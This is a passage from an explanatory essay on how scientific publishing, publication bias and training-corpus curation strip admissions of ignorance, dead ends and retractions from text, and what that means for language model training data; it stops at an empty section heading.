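# How publishing and curation remove documented ignorance from text, and what that means for language model training data

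## What documented ignorance is, and how text reaches a language model

Documented ignorance is text that records what its author did not know, tried without success, or later took back. Research produces a great deal of it, in laboratory notebooks, emails between co-authors, abandoned drafts, correction notices and referee reports (reviewers' assessments of papers submitted to a journal). Finished articles keep some of it, mostly remarks about open questions, but leave out most of the failed attempts. Editorial selection is any choice about which text survives and in what form, whether made by an author, a referee, an editor or an engineer assembling text to train a language model.

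Engineers belong on that list because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text that include the scientific literature. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe publishing as a filter that favours conclusions over process and positive results over negative ones. They argue that a model trained on published papers learns from what passes that filter, not from a snapshot of what scientists know. How strong the filter is and whether its output harms a model are empirical questions. Measuring the missing text requires first deciding what counts as missing.

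### Three kinds

Take an invented project. A university laboratory wants to know whether a soil bacterium can break down a common packaging film.

An *admission of not knowing* is a statement that a question is open, unclear or beyond the author's knowledge. For example, six weeks into a project, a group leader might write in a progress report, "We cannot tell whether the bacterium digests the plastic or only the softener mixed into it."

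Meanwhile, a doctoral student has been trying to track the breakdown by weighing the film. The notebook entry reads: "Gave up on weighing. The slime the bacteria leave behind weighs more than the plastic they remove. Switching to carbon dioxide." This is a *dead end*, a description of an approach that someone tried and abandoned, including the fact that it failed. Without that fact, the entry would read as instructions for a method that doesn't work.

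A year later the group publishes a paper whose main finding is that the film lost 40 percent of its carbon in 90 days. A colleague notices that the comparison flasks, which had no bacteria, had stood in a colder room. The group publishes a correction and withdraws the figure. The claim is now a *retracted attempt*, which is a claim or proof that someone made public and that its authors or publisher then withdrew or corrected.

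Of the three, the dead end needs the most detail to be useful. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file format for research in which each dead end has its own entry, with the hypothesis, the way it failed and the lesson. The same format strips out hedges, words such as "may" that weaken a writer's commitment, so keeping failures and keeping doubt are separate decisions. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) covers the broader category of "negative knowledge", which includes failed hypotheses, abandoned routes, rejected interpretations and unresolved anomalies. Wang's records include a scope field, which marks a failure as local, limited to a certain range of conditions, or general. In the student's entry, weighing failed for a thin film under a lot of slime, and without that scope a reader could wrongly conclude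 that weighing never works.

### What it is not

Some ignorance never becomes text. The laboratory's technician knows that film from one supplier gives odd readings but has never written this down. Bisht and colleagues call such know-how tacit knowledge, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that practitioners cannot fully put it into words. Other ignorance goes unrecorded because nobody has noticed it. If no one in the group has wondered whether the bacterium behaves differently in sunlight, no one can write that they don't know. According to Wehling's history of the idea of scientific ignorance, *Why Science Does Not Know* (2021), the philosopher Ann Kerwin was probably the first to call such cases "unknown unknowns", in 1993.

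A plain error is different because it looks like a correct result on the page, as the 40 percent figure did before anyone thought about the cold room.

A null result is a study outcome that gives no statistically significant support to the hypothesis tested. It does not by itself show that no effect exists. For example, the group might try a second bacterium and find no significant difference from the flasks without bacteria. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026), which presents an argument but no experiments, distinguishes between sound experiments with negative outcomes, methodological failures such as too small a sample, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. A sound negative experiment is a finding, because the researchers learn something from it. A methodological failure becomes a dead end once the researchers describe what went wrong. An ambiguous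 case counts as documented ignorance if they write that they cannot interpret it.

Hedges and admissions of ignorance overlap less than one might expect. *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge* (Boguslav, Salem and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The first, "The exact molecular function of SEPW1 protein is unknown to date", admits ignorance without a hedge. The second, a statement that a protein called Tax can have quite different short- and long-term effects depending on the cell, contains a hedge but doesn't admit ignorance.

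### Specified ignorance, and how to find it in text

The American sociologist Robert Merton called the useful kind of admitted ignorance "specified ignorance". According to Wehling, Merton introduced the term in passing in the 1950s and developed it in 1987, defining it as the "express recognition" of something that scientists do not yet know and must find out before knowledge can grow further. Merton saw this as "problem-finding as a prelude to problem-solving", which took skill because a beginner does not know enough to say precisely what is missing.

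Researchers are also selective about which ignorance they specify. Merton compared four schools in the sociology of deviant behaviour and found that each identified different gaps. Wehling goes further than Merton and argues that researchers leave other ignorance unspecified because it seems unimportant, is hard to study with established methods, or promises little funding or prestige. The open questions in a draft are therefore already a selected sample before any referee or editor sees them. Merton's concept also covers only problems for future research, so it leaves out abandoned methods and withdrawn figures.

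Stocking and Holstein (1993), in *Constructing and Reconstructing Scientific Ignorance*, treated statements about the unknown as "ignorance claims", which scientists and journalists make just as they make other claims. Treated this way, the statements can be counted, and Boguslav and colleagues counted them in research on prenatal nutrition. They collected 1,643 open-access articles and read 736 of the abstracts by hand, looking for cues, which are words or short phrases that signal missing or incomplete knowledge. The abstracts averaged seven statements of ignorance each (one had 24, some had none) and contained 897 different cues in total. The researchers then grouped the cues by what a scientist would have to do about the gap: explore an unknown, gather more evidence, or settle a dispute. Two annotators applied the scheme to 60 full articles, adding new cues as they found them. These additions,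 along with cues from earlier studies of hedging, brought the list to 1,890.

| Category | Example cues | Cues in the list | Uses in 60 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered by this work | aim, sought, to determine | 58 | 310 |
| Full unknown | do not know, elusive, still unclear | 137 | 191 |
| Explicit question | a question mark, what, why | 17 | 84 |
| Incomplete evidence | has been suggested, no studies, possibly | 619 | 3,628 |
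| Superficial relationship | associated, correlate, link | 133 | 1,953 |
| Probable understanding | most likely, it is clear, thus | 119 | 749 |
| Anomaly or curious finding | surprisingly, interestingly | 89 | 501 |
| Alternative options or controversy | whether, cannot rule out | 193 | 933 |
| Difficult task | not feasible, variability | 69 | 164 |
| Problem or complication | error, insufficient | 86 | 352 |
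| Future work | further study, are needed | 201 | 535 |
| Future prediction | expect, if so | 17 | 173 |
| Important consideration | crucial, cautious | 152 | 717 |

Cues alone are unreliable because almost every one also appears in sentences that don't express ignorance. Even "unknown" does, since statisticians use it for the parameters they are about to estimate. The annotators therefore worked from positive and negative examples, and reached agreement scores of 87 percent on which sentences to mark and 78 percent on the category.

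The annotators marked 3,852 of 7,304 sentences, just over half, as statements of ignorance. *RecSOI* (Bibal, Salem and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that recommends research topics from such statements, also puts the share at about half. This is weak evidence against the complaint that publishing removes ignorance from text, because the annotation categories are very broad. Incomplete evidence and superficial relationship make up 54 percent of the uses, and a sentence in which one variable "correlates" with another mostly reports a finding. Bibal and colleagues kept only five categories as real pointers to new research: full unknown, explicit question, problem or complication, future work and future prediction. Those five account for 13 percent of the uses, or about 22 per article, and a few articles with very many cues pull that average up. Researchers in prenatal nutrition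 do regularly admit to not knowing things, but in far fewer than half of their sentences. All of this evidence comes from that one small field, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in physics or history.

None of the 13 categories is for dead ends or retractions. A mistake can appear under "problem or complication", but only as a cause for concern. So the many admissions in these articles are not evidence of how common dead ends or retractions are.

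Later detectors have the same blind spot, in one case by design. In *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) built a rule-based system that looks for sentences in which writers explicitly express absent, insufficient or imprecise knowledge. It also labels whether the uncertainty is the writers' own or comes from earlier studies. On 975 sentences from 312 articles in several disciplines, it was right 80.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best language model they had fine-tuned for the task. One of its rules discards a sentence if it contains a rebuttal, such as "no evidence to support this hypothesis". That is sensible for a detector of uncertainty, since such a sentence is a claim, but the sentence may also be the paper's only trace of a hypothesis that failed.

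Language models can also do this work. In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues (2025) asked several models to extract stated knowledge gaps from biodiversity assessments, and the best scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On COVID-19 papers, where authors often signalled a gap through a contrast or an unusual number rather than a cue word, the best single model, GPT-5, found 64 percent of the marked gaps. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these scores are better read as a lower bound.

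### Hard cases

The taxonomy counts "more research is needed" under future work, a category with about nine uses per article. By Merton's standard of "specified ignorance", a sentence should specify a question that someone could answer. "Future studies should check whether the bacterium works below 10 degrees" meets that standard. Authors often write "more research is needed" out of habit, without specifying a question, so it is an admission of ignorance only in form. Any count that treats the two sentences alike will overstate how much ignorance survives in print.

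Scientists also state knowledge gaps to promote their own work. The introduction to the bacterium paper might include the sentence "No one has yet tested this organism on packaging film" to show that the paper deserves to exist. The sociologist Gaudet observes that scientists routinely use knowledge gaps to secure funding and to argue for a paper's relevance, and Ningrum and colleagues note that writers cite other people's uncertainty to persuade. A gap can be real and also help to win a grant, so a self-serving motive does not disqualify the statement. This sentence doesn't count as documented ignorance because the researchers already had the answer when they wrote the introduction. Boguslav and colleagues gave such sentences their own category, "question answered by this work", and Bibal and colleagues dropped that category for much the same reason. If the paper settles only part of the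 question, the unanswered part still counts.

Limitations paragraphs usually fit the definition, but not every sentence in them does. "We therefore do not know whether the result holds in other soils" admits ignorance, while "All our soil came from one farm" only states a fact about the study. Salem and colleagues would call the farm sentence an implicit gap, one that a reader can infer although no author stated it. In their example, a compound improves a biological marker in mice, but the marker tracks patients' health poorly, so nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. They also hid the closing statements about future directions in 212 paragraphs and asked models to infer them, and they consider the results strong. If that ability holds up, a model could reconstruct some admissions that authors left out, but it would be inferring them from the literature, not recording what the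 authors doubted.

The last case, a wrong claim whose author never learned that it was wrong, is not documented ignorance. Wehling points out that Ludwik Fleck, the bacteriologist whose 1935 book argued that scientific training makes people blind to whatever contradicts it, did not distinguish missing knowledge from false belief. The study of training text has to distinguish them, because nothing in an undiscovered error marks it as one. Suppose a rival laboratory had refuted the 40 percent figure and the original group had kept silent. The refutation would be an ordinary finding, and the first paper would be an uncorrected error. It would not be a retracted attempt, because neither the authors nor the publisher withdrew anything.

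### From the laboratory to the model

Research is attempted, written up, submitted, published and cited, and the text about it is crawled, filtered and weighted. That text can disappear at any of these stages, and the packaging-film project shows what can go wrong at each.

When the student tries the weighing method and it fails, three lines go into the notebook, but nobody writes the failure up for outsiders. This early loss can be large. Lee cites a finding by Franco and colleagues that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results in a set of publicly funded experiments. If the student does add a paragraph about the failure to the draft, a co-author may cut it before submission to save space, or a referee may later call it a distraction. The editor may also reject the whole paper because its result is negative. This is an example of publication bias, the tendency for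 a study's outcome to affect whether it is published. Once the paper is out, others who cite it repeat the 40 percent figure but seldom the paragraph on limitations, and some keep repeating the figure after the correction.

Corpus builders handle the next stages. They assemble the corpus, the collection of text used to train a model. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, may collect the article but miss the correction notice, which is on a separate page. It can't collect the notebook, which is in a drawer. A quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents stay in the corpus, may remove a forum thread in which the student asked strangers for help with the slime. The builders also set the data mixture, the proportions in which different sources enter the training corpus, and these may differ from the proportions collected. If forum threads make up 1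 percent of the collected text, the builders can repeat them until they supply 3 percent of the training text, or include so few that they supply almost none of it.

Text does not always follow this sequence. A crawler can collect a paper that nobody cites, and forum posts and public notebooks skip the journal stages altogether. Citation makes copies of a claim without its caveat, so the training data contains the claim many times and the caveat once. Still, small disadvantages compound. If dead ends passed each of the seven steps after the attempt at 80 percent of the rate of successes, their number relative to successes would fall to 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of its level in the laboratory. The 80 percent is made up, and real steps differ a lot from one another, but the total loss can be severe even if the loss at each step is small.

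Where the loss occurs also matters, because corpus builders can relax a filter or raise a weight, but they cannot recover a paragraph that no one wrote. For this reason, Bisht and colleagues argue that neither more training on the same literature nor a search tool will give a model the failures missing from it.

The text that remains is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Throughout the corpus, the model predicts the next piece of text (a word or part of one), and its internal numbers are adjusted to make the actual next piece more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text in the style of the text it was trained on. Given the opening of a methods section, for example, it writes a methods section. If accounts of methods in the corpus rarely end in failure, the model's accounts will rarely end in failure either.

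Few people use a base model directly. Developers first shape how it answers through post-training, which is further training on examples, preferences or rewards. For instance, human raters may score pairs of answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Post-training can change how often a model's answers admit ignorance without changing the text the base model was trained on. A model's answers also may not reflect everything it can judge. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that six systems were 89 to 99 percent accurate in judging whether earlier work had studied a question, but their ordinary answers seldom stated plainly that a question was open. The lack of an admission of ignorance in a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence that its training corpus lacked such admissions.

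## Studies that found nothing and were not published

Suppose the packaging-film group gets a null result with its second bacterium. Before that result can appear in a journal, the student has to finish the analysis instead of moving on to a third bacterium, and the group leader has to think a paper is worth two months of the student's time. Once they submit it, an editor decides whether to send it to referees and, after reading their reports, whether to accept it. If the editor rejects it, the group can try another journal or give up.

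Publication bias can arise because journals reject null results or because authors never write them up. Authors can still post a rejected manuscript online, but a study that was never written up leaves no text to publish, crawl or train on. Published papers alone can't show which happened, because the null results are missing either way.

### A set of studies with a visible denominator

Most researchers who study publication bias have to guess how many studies scientists ran. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, avoided this by using the archive of TESS, a US government-funded programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. A typical experiment varies the wording of a question at random. The programme has accepted 22.9 percent of proposals since 2010 and requires a sample large enough to detect the expected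 effect. Every study in the archive therefore passed a quality check before anyone knew its result.

Franco and colleagues searched for papers from all 249 studies from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. After dropping book chapters and cases they couldn't classify, they had 221 studies. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They relied on the researchers' descriptions and did not reanalyse the data, reasoning that a researcher's own view of a result determines whether it leads to a paper.

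| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published in a journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4.4%) | 31 (34.1%) | 56 (61.5%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12.2%) | 32 (39.0%) | 40 (48.8%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (64.6%) | 7 (14.6%) | 10 (20.8%) |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null results to reach a journal, and nearly all of that difference arose before submission, because researchers wrote up null results less often. Of the 17 null studies that researchers wrote up, 10 (59 percent) reached a journal, compared with 56 of the 87 strong studies they wrote up (64 percent). If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and 59 percent of those papers had still been published, about 56 percent of all null studies would have reached a journal instead of 21 percent. If they had written up only the same 17 null studies, but those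 had been published at the same rate as strong ones, the share would have risen only to 23 percent.

Journals may still be biased against null results. Seventeen papers is a small sample, and researchers presumably wrote up the null results they thought had the best chance of being published. Researchers also try to predict what editors will do. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had abandoned the project because they believed null results had no publication potential, some even though they found the result interesting. Nine had given priority to other work. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

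### Are authors right to expect rejection?

The evidence on journals is mixed. Franco and colleagues cite a series of studies of medical journals and conferences that found little or no editorial bias against null results. But there are many stories like that of the psychologist Chris Chambers, who recalls in *A vaccine against bias* that a referee wrote of his first paper in 1999, "The methods are solid but the findings are not very important."

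The largest recent survey, *The state of null results* (2025) by the publisher Springer Nature, reports answers from 11,069 researchers. Among the 7,057 counted as having produced null results, 68 percent had shared them or tried to, often only in conversation or at a conference, and 30 percent had submitted a paper based mainly on them to a journal. Of the 2,119 who had submitted one, 58 percent said their most recent submission was accepted and 37 percent said it was rejected. Yet 82 percent of all respondents thought journals were less likely to accept null results.

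A null result can take several submissions to get accepted. One American physicist in the survey had a null result rejected three times, where a positive one typically took a single submission. A Danish medical researcher spent two years sending a paper to 11 more journals after a first rejection, and had to make it sound less negative. The survey can't show whether journals treat null and positive results equally, because it had no question about how many attempts a positive result takes, its respondents chose to answer questions about null results, and Springer Nature runs journals that publish them. Still, a 58 percent acceptance rate is evidence against the belief that null results are unpublishable.

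Clinical trials show a similar gap. According to De Vries and colleagues, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. Public trial registries make such comparisons easier in medicine than in most fields. Negative drug trials appear to be published more often than null survey experiments, perhaps because trials are too expensive to leave unreported.

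### What the published record looks like

When the total number of studies conducted is unknown, researchers instead measure how many published papers report positive results. Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had "tested" a hypothesis. The share reporting support rose from about 70 percent to about 86 percent, a relative increase of more than 22 percent. The trend may not hold everywhere or by every measure. A later study, *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, reports that negative results "are increasing rapidly too".

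In psychology the share is even higher. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly chosen papers and found that 96 percent reported support for it.

A newer study, *Biomedical Studies Published With Negative Results Over the Past Decade* by Varkey, Thomas and Gourna Paleoudis, examined the first 300 eligible experimental papers of each year from 2014 to 2024 and found that two to six a year, at most 2 percent, had solely negative results. It describes a downward trend, from six papers in 2014 to three in 2024, but with numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance. The count is also strict, because it excludes papers that report both negative and positive results.

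Machine learning has the same pattern. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to use neural networks to approximately solve the equations that describe flowing air and water faster than conventional programs do. Of 82 articles that compared speeds, 76 claimed that the neural network was faster, four claimed that it was slower, and two gave varied or similar results. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

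McGreivy and Hakim judged the comparisons behind those wins unfair in 60 of the 76 articles, for example because the conventional program was running at far higher accuracy than the network. They repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger conventional methods, and the conventional method won seven. A failure can therefore be published as a success because of how the researchers set up the comparison.

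McGreivy and Hakim also offer what they call a natural experiment. They randomly selected 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a type of network that specialists know to be much slower than conventional programs on these problems. Only 8 percent of the abstracts reported a speed comparison, against 80 percent for the 76 articles in which the network outperformed the conventional program. This overstates the difference, because the 76 articles were, unlike the 60, required to contain a speed comparison. Only seven of the 60 compared speeds anywhere, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the 76. The stronger evidence of bias is that the other 53 papers didn't mention a comparison that their authors would have expected the network to lose. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

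### How much can non-publication explain?

Take 100 studies, of which 30 succeed and 70 do not, and apply the TESS publication rates:

- 30 successes × 61.5 percent = 18.5 published
- 70 failures × 20.8 percent = 14.6 published

Successes then make up 18.5 of 33.1 published papers, or 56 percent. Someone who reads only journals would think this research succeeds more than half the time, when it succeeds less than a third of the time. That is a serious distortion, but 56 percent is still far below 96 percent.

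The same calculation works for any starting point using odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Publication at these rates multiplies the odds by 61.5/20.8, or about 2.96. A literature with 96 percent successes has odds of 24 to 1, so the odds before publication were about 8.1 to 1, which means 89 percent of studies succeeded. If only 30 of every 100 studies had succeeded, successes would have to be 56 times as likely as failures to be published for the literature to reach 96 percent. With 61.5 percent of successes published, fewer than one of the 70 failures would get into print.

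The TESS rates may understate how often null results go unpublished in other fields. Franco and colleagues argue that TESS researchers have more reason than most to publish a null result, because they competed for a place and obtained high-quality data.

The example also ignores mixed results, which greatly affect how many studies count as successes. Strong results made up 41 percent of the TESS studies and 53 percent of the published ones. Including mixed results raises those shares to 78 and 91 percent. Counting partial support as positive would therefore make the published record look much like the one Fanelli found, without changing how much text is missing. But for the published record to reach 96 percent positive, about 90 percent of studies would still have to succeed, even with mixed results counted as successes.

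Non-publication alone can't explain psychology's published record unless nearly nine in ten studies get positive results. Selective reporting within papers probably contributes too. In political science, for instance, Franco and colleagues found that TESS questionnaires measured an average of 8.7 outcomes, while the resulting articles reported 5.5.

### Do researchers simply pick likely hypotheses?

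Laboratories that test only ideas they are almost sure of will report mostly successes without hiding any failures. Fanelli gives "less pioneering" research as one explanation for the rising share of positive papers. In Ball (2016), *No result, no problem?*, the quantum physicist Alexander Lvovsky says it has become common in quantum optics to publish experiments whose outcome everyone knew in advance, with an exciting interpretation attached. He blames the preference for positive results for pushing young scientists towards safe questions. In that case there is no unpublished failure to recover, because nobody ran the risky study.

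Safe choices can't explain the figures in psychology, however, because of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. If a share π of tested hypotheses is true, and researchers use the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the expected share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05.

Even if every hypothesis is true, the share of studies that find a statistically significant effect shouldn't exceed their average power, meaning their average chance of detecting a real effect. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* applies this argument to studies of whether repeating a statement makes people believe it. Of 129 studies that tested the overall effect statistically, 124 (96 percent) reported it, which would require average power of 96 percent even if the effect were real every time. Estimates of average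 power for psychology as a whole are below 50 percent, and perhaps as low as 35 percent.

If every hypothesis were true and studies had 50 percent power, half of all studies would find a positive result, and publication at the TESS rates would raise that share to 75 percent among published studies. Explaining the even higher share in the published literature would require much better power than these estimates suggest, or some other form of selection. The illusory truth studies suggest that journals aren't the main cause of the high share in that field, since it was similar in published and unpublished work.

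### Registered reports

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its plan, before the results exist. Authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, which referees review and the authors may revise. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. They can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned. The format prevents editors from rejecting a paper because its result is null, and it removes authors' main reason for not writing up null results.

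According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace a prototype to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s.

Scheel and colleagues compared their 152 standard papers with all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the standard papers. If 44 percent were the true success rate in psychology, publication at the TESS rates would raise the success rate among published studies to 70 percent, leaving 26 points of the gap unexplained.

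But 44 percent may be lower than the true rate. Researchers with a doubtful hypothesis have the most to gain from a guarantee of publication, so registered reports could attract studies that were likely to fail. Many are also replications, which people often undertake because they distrust the original finding. The preprint of *An excess of positive results* also compares the two groups without direct replications, and the gap stays large, with positive results in 96 percent of standard papers and 50 percent of registered reports.

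O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but left open whether the format caused the difference. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers reviewed registered reports and standard papers on similar topics. They rated the two equally novel and creative, and the registered reports more rigorous. This is some evidence against the idea that registered reports attract more speculative hypotheses, but a novel hypothesis isn't necessarily less likely to be true than an old one.

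Gaps are also smaller when registered reports are grouped with ordinary preregistered studies, in which researchers file a plan but no journal promises to publish the results. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two such comparisons. One found positive results in 64 percent of preregistered papers and 79 percent of the others, and the second found 48 and 66 percent. These gaps of 15 and 18 points are much smaller than the earlier gap of 52. Ordinary preregistration is a weaker safeguard, which could explain part of the difference. But the standard papers in these comparisons also had fewer positive results, 79 and 66 percent rather than 96, so the choice of papers and the way of coding them must matter a good deal.

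Together, the power argument and the registered reports make it very likely that psychology's published record is biased towards positive results. The size of the bias is much less certain, and 52 percentage points is best treated as a high estimate. None of these comparisons covers physics, mathematics or the humanities.

### Was leaving failures unpublished sensible?

There is a reasonable case for leaving failed studies in the file drawer, the traditional name for where unpublished studies end up. Writing up a failure takes time, refereeing it takes other people's time, and anyone who might benefit has to find it. According to Lee, sharing what worked was the natural priority as long as finding a relevant failure took more effort than trying again.

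The doctoral student's weighing method, for example, took perhaps a week to try. Searching the literature for another group that had weighed film under the same kind of slime could take just as long and would probably turn up nothing. A search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a record, multiplied by the time the experiment would take, exceeds the time spent searching. For a week's work and a one-in-20 chance, that limits the search to about two hours.

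Critics of publishing null results also worry about quality. The physicist Jian Wu tells Ball that referees struggle to judge a null result because many things, including bad technique, could explain it. The psychologist Brian Nosek replies that incompetent work can produce positive results too. He responds to the complaint that scientists already have too much to read by calling for better search rather than less publishing.

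Most failures that interest journals also took much longer than a week. If the abandoned study took a year, the same one-in-20 chance justifies two and a half weeks of searching. In the Springer Nature survey, 27 percent of respondents said they had changed planned research to avoid duplicating someone's null result, and 13 percent said they had cancelled planned research for that reason. An engineer in Finland heard from a stranger who had dropped a similar study after reading the engineer's paper. These are self-reports, but they show that some researchers do find the null results they need.

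The defence works better for individuals than for science as a whole. Writing up a failure takes a group's time and mostly helps other people, so the group can be right not to publish even when everyone would gain if it did. Citations don't make up for that time. An American materials scientist in the survey published data showing that one line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. Work in the area essentially stopped, so the paper received few citations because nobody was left to cite it. The scarcity of published failures also discourages people from searching for them, which leaves little reason to write up more.

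Leaving null results unpublished also misleads readers about which effects are real, a harm that the argument about duplicated work leaves out. Suppose 20 laboratories each test an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one of them will get a significant result by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, readers see one success and no failures, and they can't detect the error however carefully they read the paper.

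Language models have made searching much easier, which removes much of the original justification for leaving failures unpublished. But writing them up still takes work, and Lee concedes that a flood of low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. The justification remains strong for small failures with an obvious cause, but it is weak for well-designed studies like those in TESS, where a null result is informative and somebody has already paid for the study.

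### A null result is not proof of no effect

Authors often describe null results wrongly, which would reduce the benefit of publishing more of them. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results*, point out that a non-significant result can arise because no meaningful difference exists, or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. Authors who write "no effect" in both cases hide the fact that the second kind of result leaves the question open.

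In *Reforming Statistics* (2026), the statistician Sander Greenland discusses a study of whether an exposure in the womb was linked to autism. The p-value for no association was 0.0505, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The data fitted every hazard ratio from 1.01 to 2.58 better than they fitted a ratio of 1, which means no association. (A hazard ratio of 2.58 means that exposed children receive the diagnosis at about two and a half times the rate of others.) More than a dozen other studies had found ratios as high or higher. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the exposure "was not associated with" autism. Warnings against such conclusions go back at least to Karl Pearson in 1906.

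Tomek and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. The packaging-film group would first decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points of carbon loss. It would then run two tests, one to rule out a difference of +5 points or more and one to rule out −5 points or less. If the data are compatible with anything from −2 to +3 points, both tests succeed, and the group can write that the second bacterium makes no meaningful difference. If the range is −4 to +20, the result is also non-significant, but the group can only write that it doesn't know whether the second bacterium makes a meaningful difference.

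In its announcement of the work, the University of Oxford says the misreading appears in about 50 percent of research papers and conference presentations. If the rate is close to that, a campaign to publish null results would also put many false statements of "no effect" into print, unless authors report the range of effects consistent with their data.

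## False starts that finished papers and proofs leave out

Even when a study reaches a journal, its authors usually leave out much of what went wrong. The packaging-film paper will explain how the group measured carbon dioxide. It probably won't mention that the student first tried weighing the film, and readers won't be able to tell that anything is missing.

### Medawar's argument

The best-known complaint about this omission is Peter Medawar's *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), a BBC talk that later writers date to 1963. Medawar, an immunologist and Nobel laureate, answered yes, meaning that the standard form of a paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work, not that scientists misreport their facts.

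Medawar's argument starts from the order of the sections. In the results section of a biology paper, authors list their findings without interpreting them, as if they had expected nothing in particular. They wait until the discussion to ask whether the findings mean anything. Medawar says this order reflects induction, a theory of discovery he traces mainly to John Stuart Mill. In this theory, scientists observe without prejudice, and general truths emerge from the accumulated facts.

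Medawar gives three reasons why the theory is wrong. Nobody observes without prejudice, because past experience shapes what people notice. Mill treated discovering a general statement and proving it as a single act, but in science they are separate. And no one can be certain of a generalisation that contains more information than the observations it is based on.

Medawar thought that scientists start with a guess and then test it. The guess determines which observations they treat as relevant and which methods they choose or discard. A paper that hides the guess therefore gives "a totally misleading narrative" of the scientists' thinking. He wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that their hypotheses came from imagination.

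Medawar's complaint is narrower than people often take it to be. He wanted authors to restore their expectations, not their failures. He called the methods section, where the failed weighing would belong, "OK". If the group followed his advice, its paper would open with the hunch about the bacterium and could still leave out the weighing.

Later writers have broadened the complaint. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, say that authors now state their hypotheses more openly but still leave out the thinking behind them, and sometimes devise them afterwards to fit the data. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, adds that papers omit the paths researchers decided not to take, and that the first figure often shows the last experiment. Both papers rely on working scientists' observations rather than measurements.

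### Comparing papers with notebooks and drafts

According to American Scientist (2005), the historian Frederic Holmes used notebooks, letters and, where possible, interviews to reconstruct the work of experimenters from Antoine Lavoisier, the 18th-century chemist, to Hans Krebs. Lavoisier announced a new theory with great assurance, but Holmes found a much more anxious investigator in the notebooks. Times Higher Education's *In search of that Eureka moment* reports Holmes's view that day-to-day accounts can dispel the illusion that research follows a logical course to an inevitable conclusion, provided the historian doesn't compress them too much.

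Writing up research also adds to it. In a passage that Schneider quotes in *QOTD*, Holmes concludes from Lavoisier's drafts that new developments came from the effort to set out ideas and evidence on paper. A finished paper can therefore contain reasoning that was never in the notebook. Drafts also record dead ends, since they preserve arguments that the author later dropped.

In *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner*, the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina draws on a year of observation in 1976–77 in a group working on plant proteins. She later compared the first and final versions of a scientific paper, and the reasons for the research stated in the paper with those in the laboratory. Her review of similar work, *New developments in science studies*, describes the logic of research as "opportunistic". Kozlov and Stuart (2024), in *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories*,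 summarise her view that scientists write with likely critics and allies in mind. If so, authors have a reason to cut a false start even when there is room for it, because critics could attack it.

These are close studies of a few cases, and Holmes's subjects were famous. They can show that papers differ from the work behind them, but not how often papers leave out failures.

### From dissertation to article

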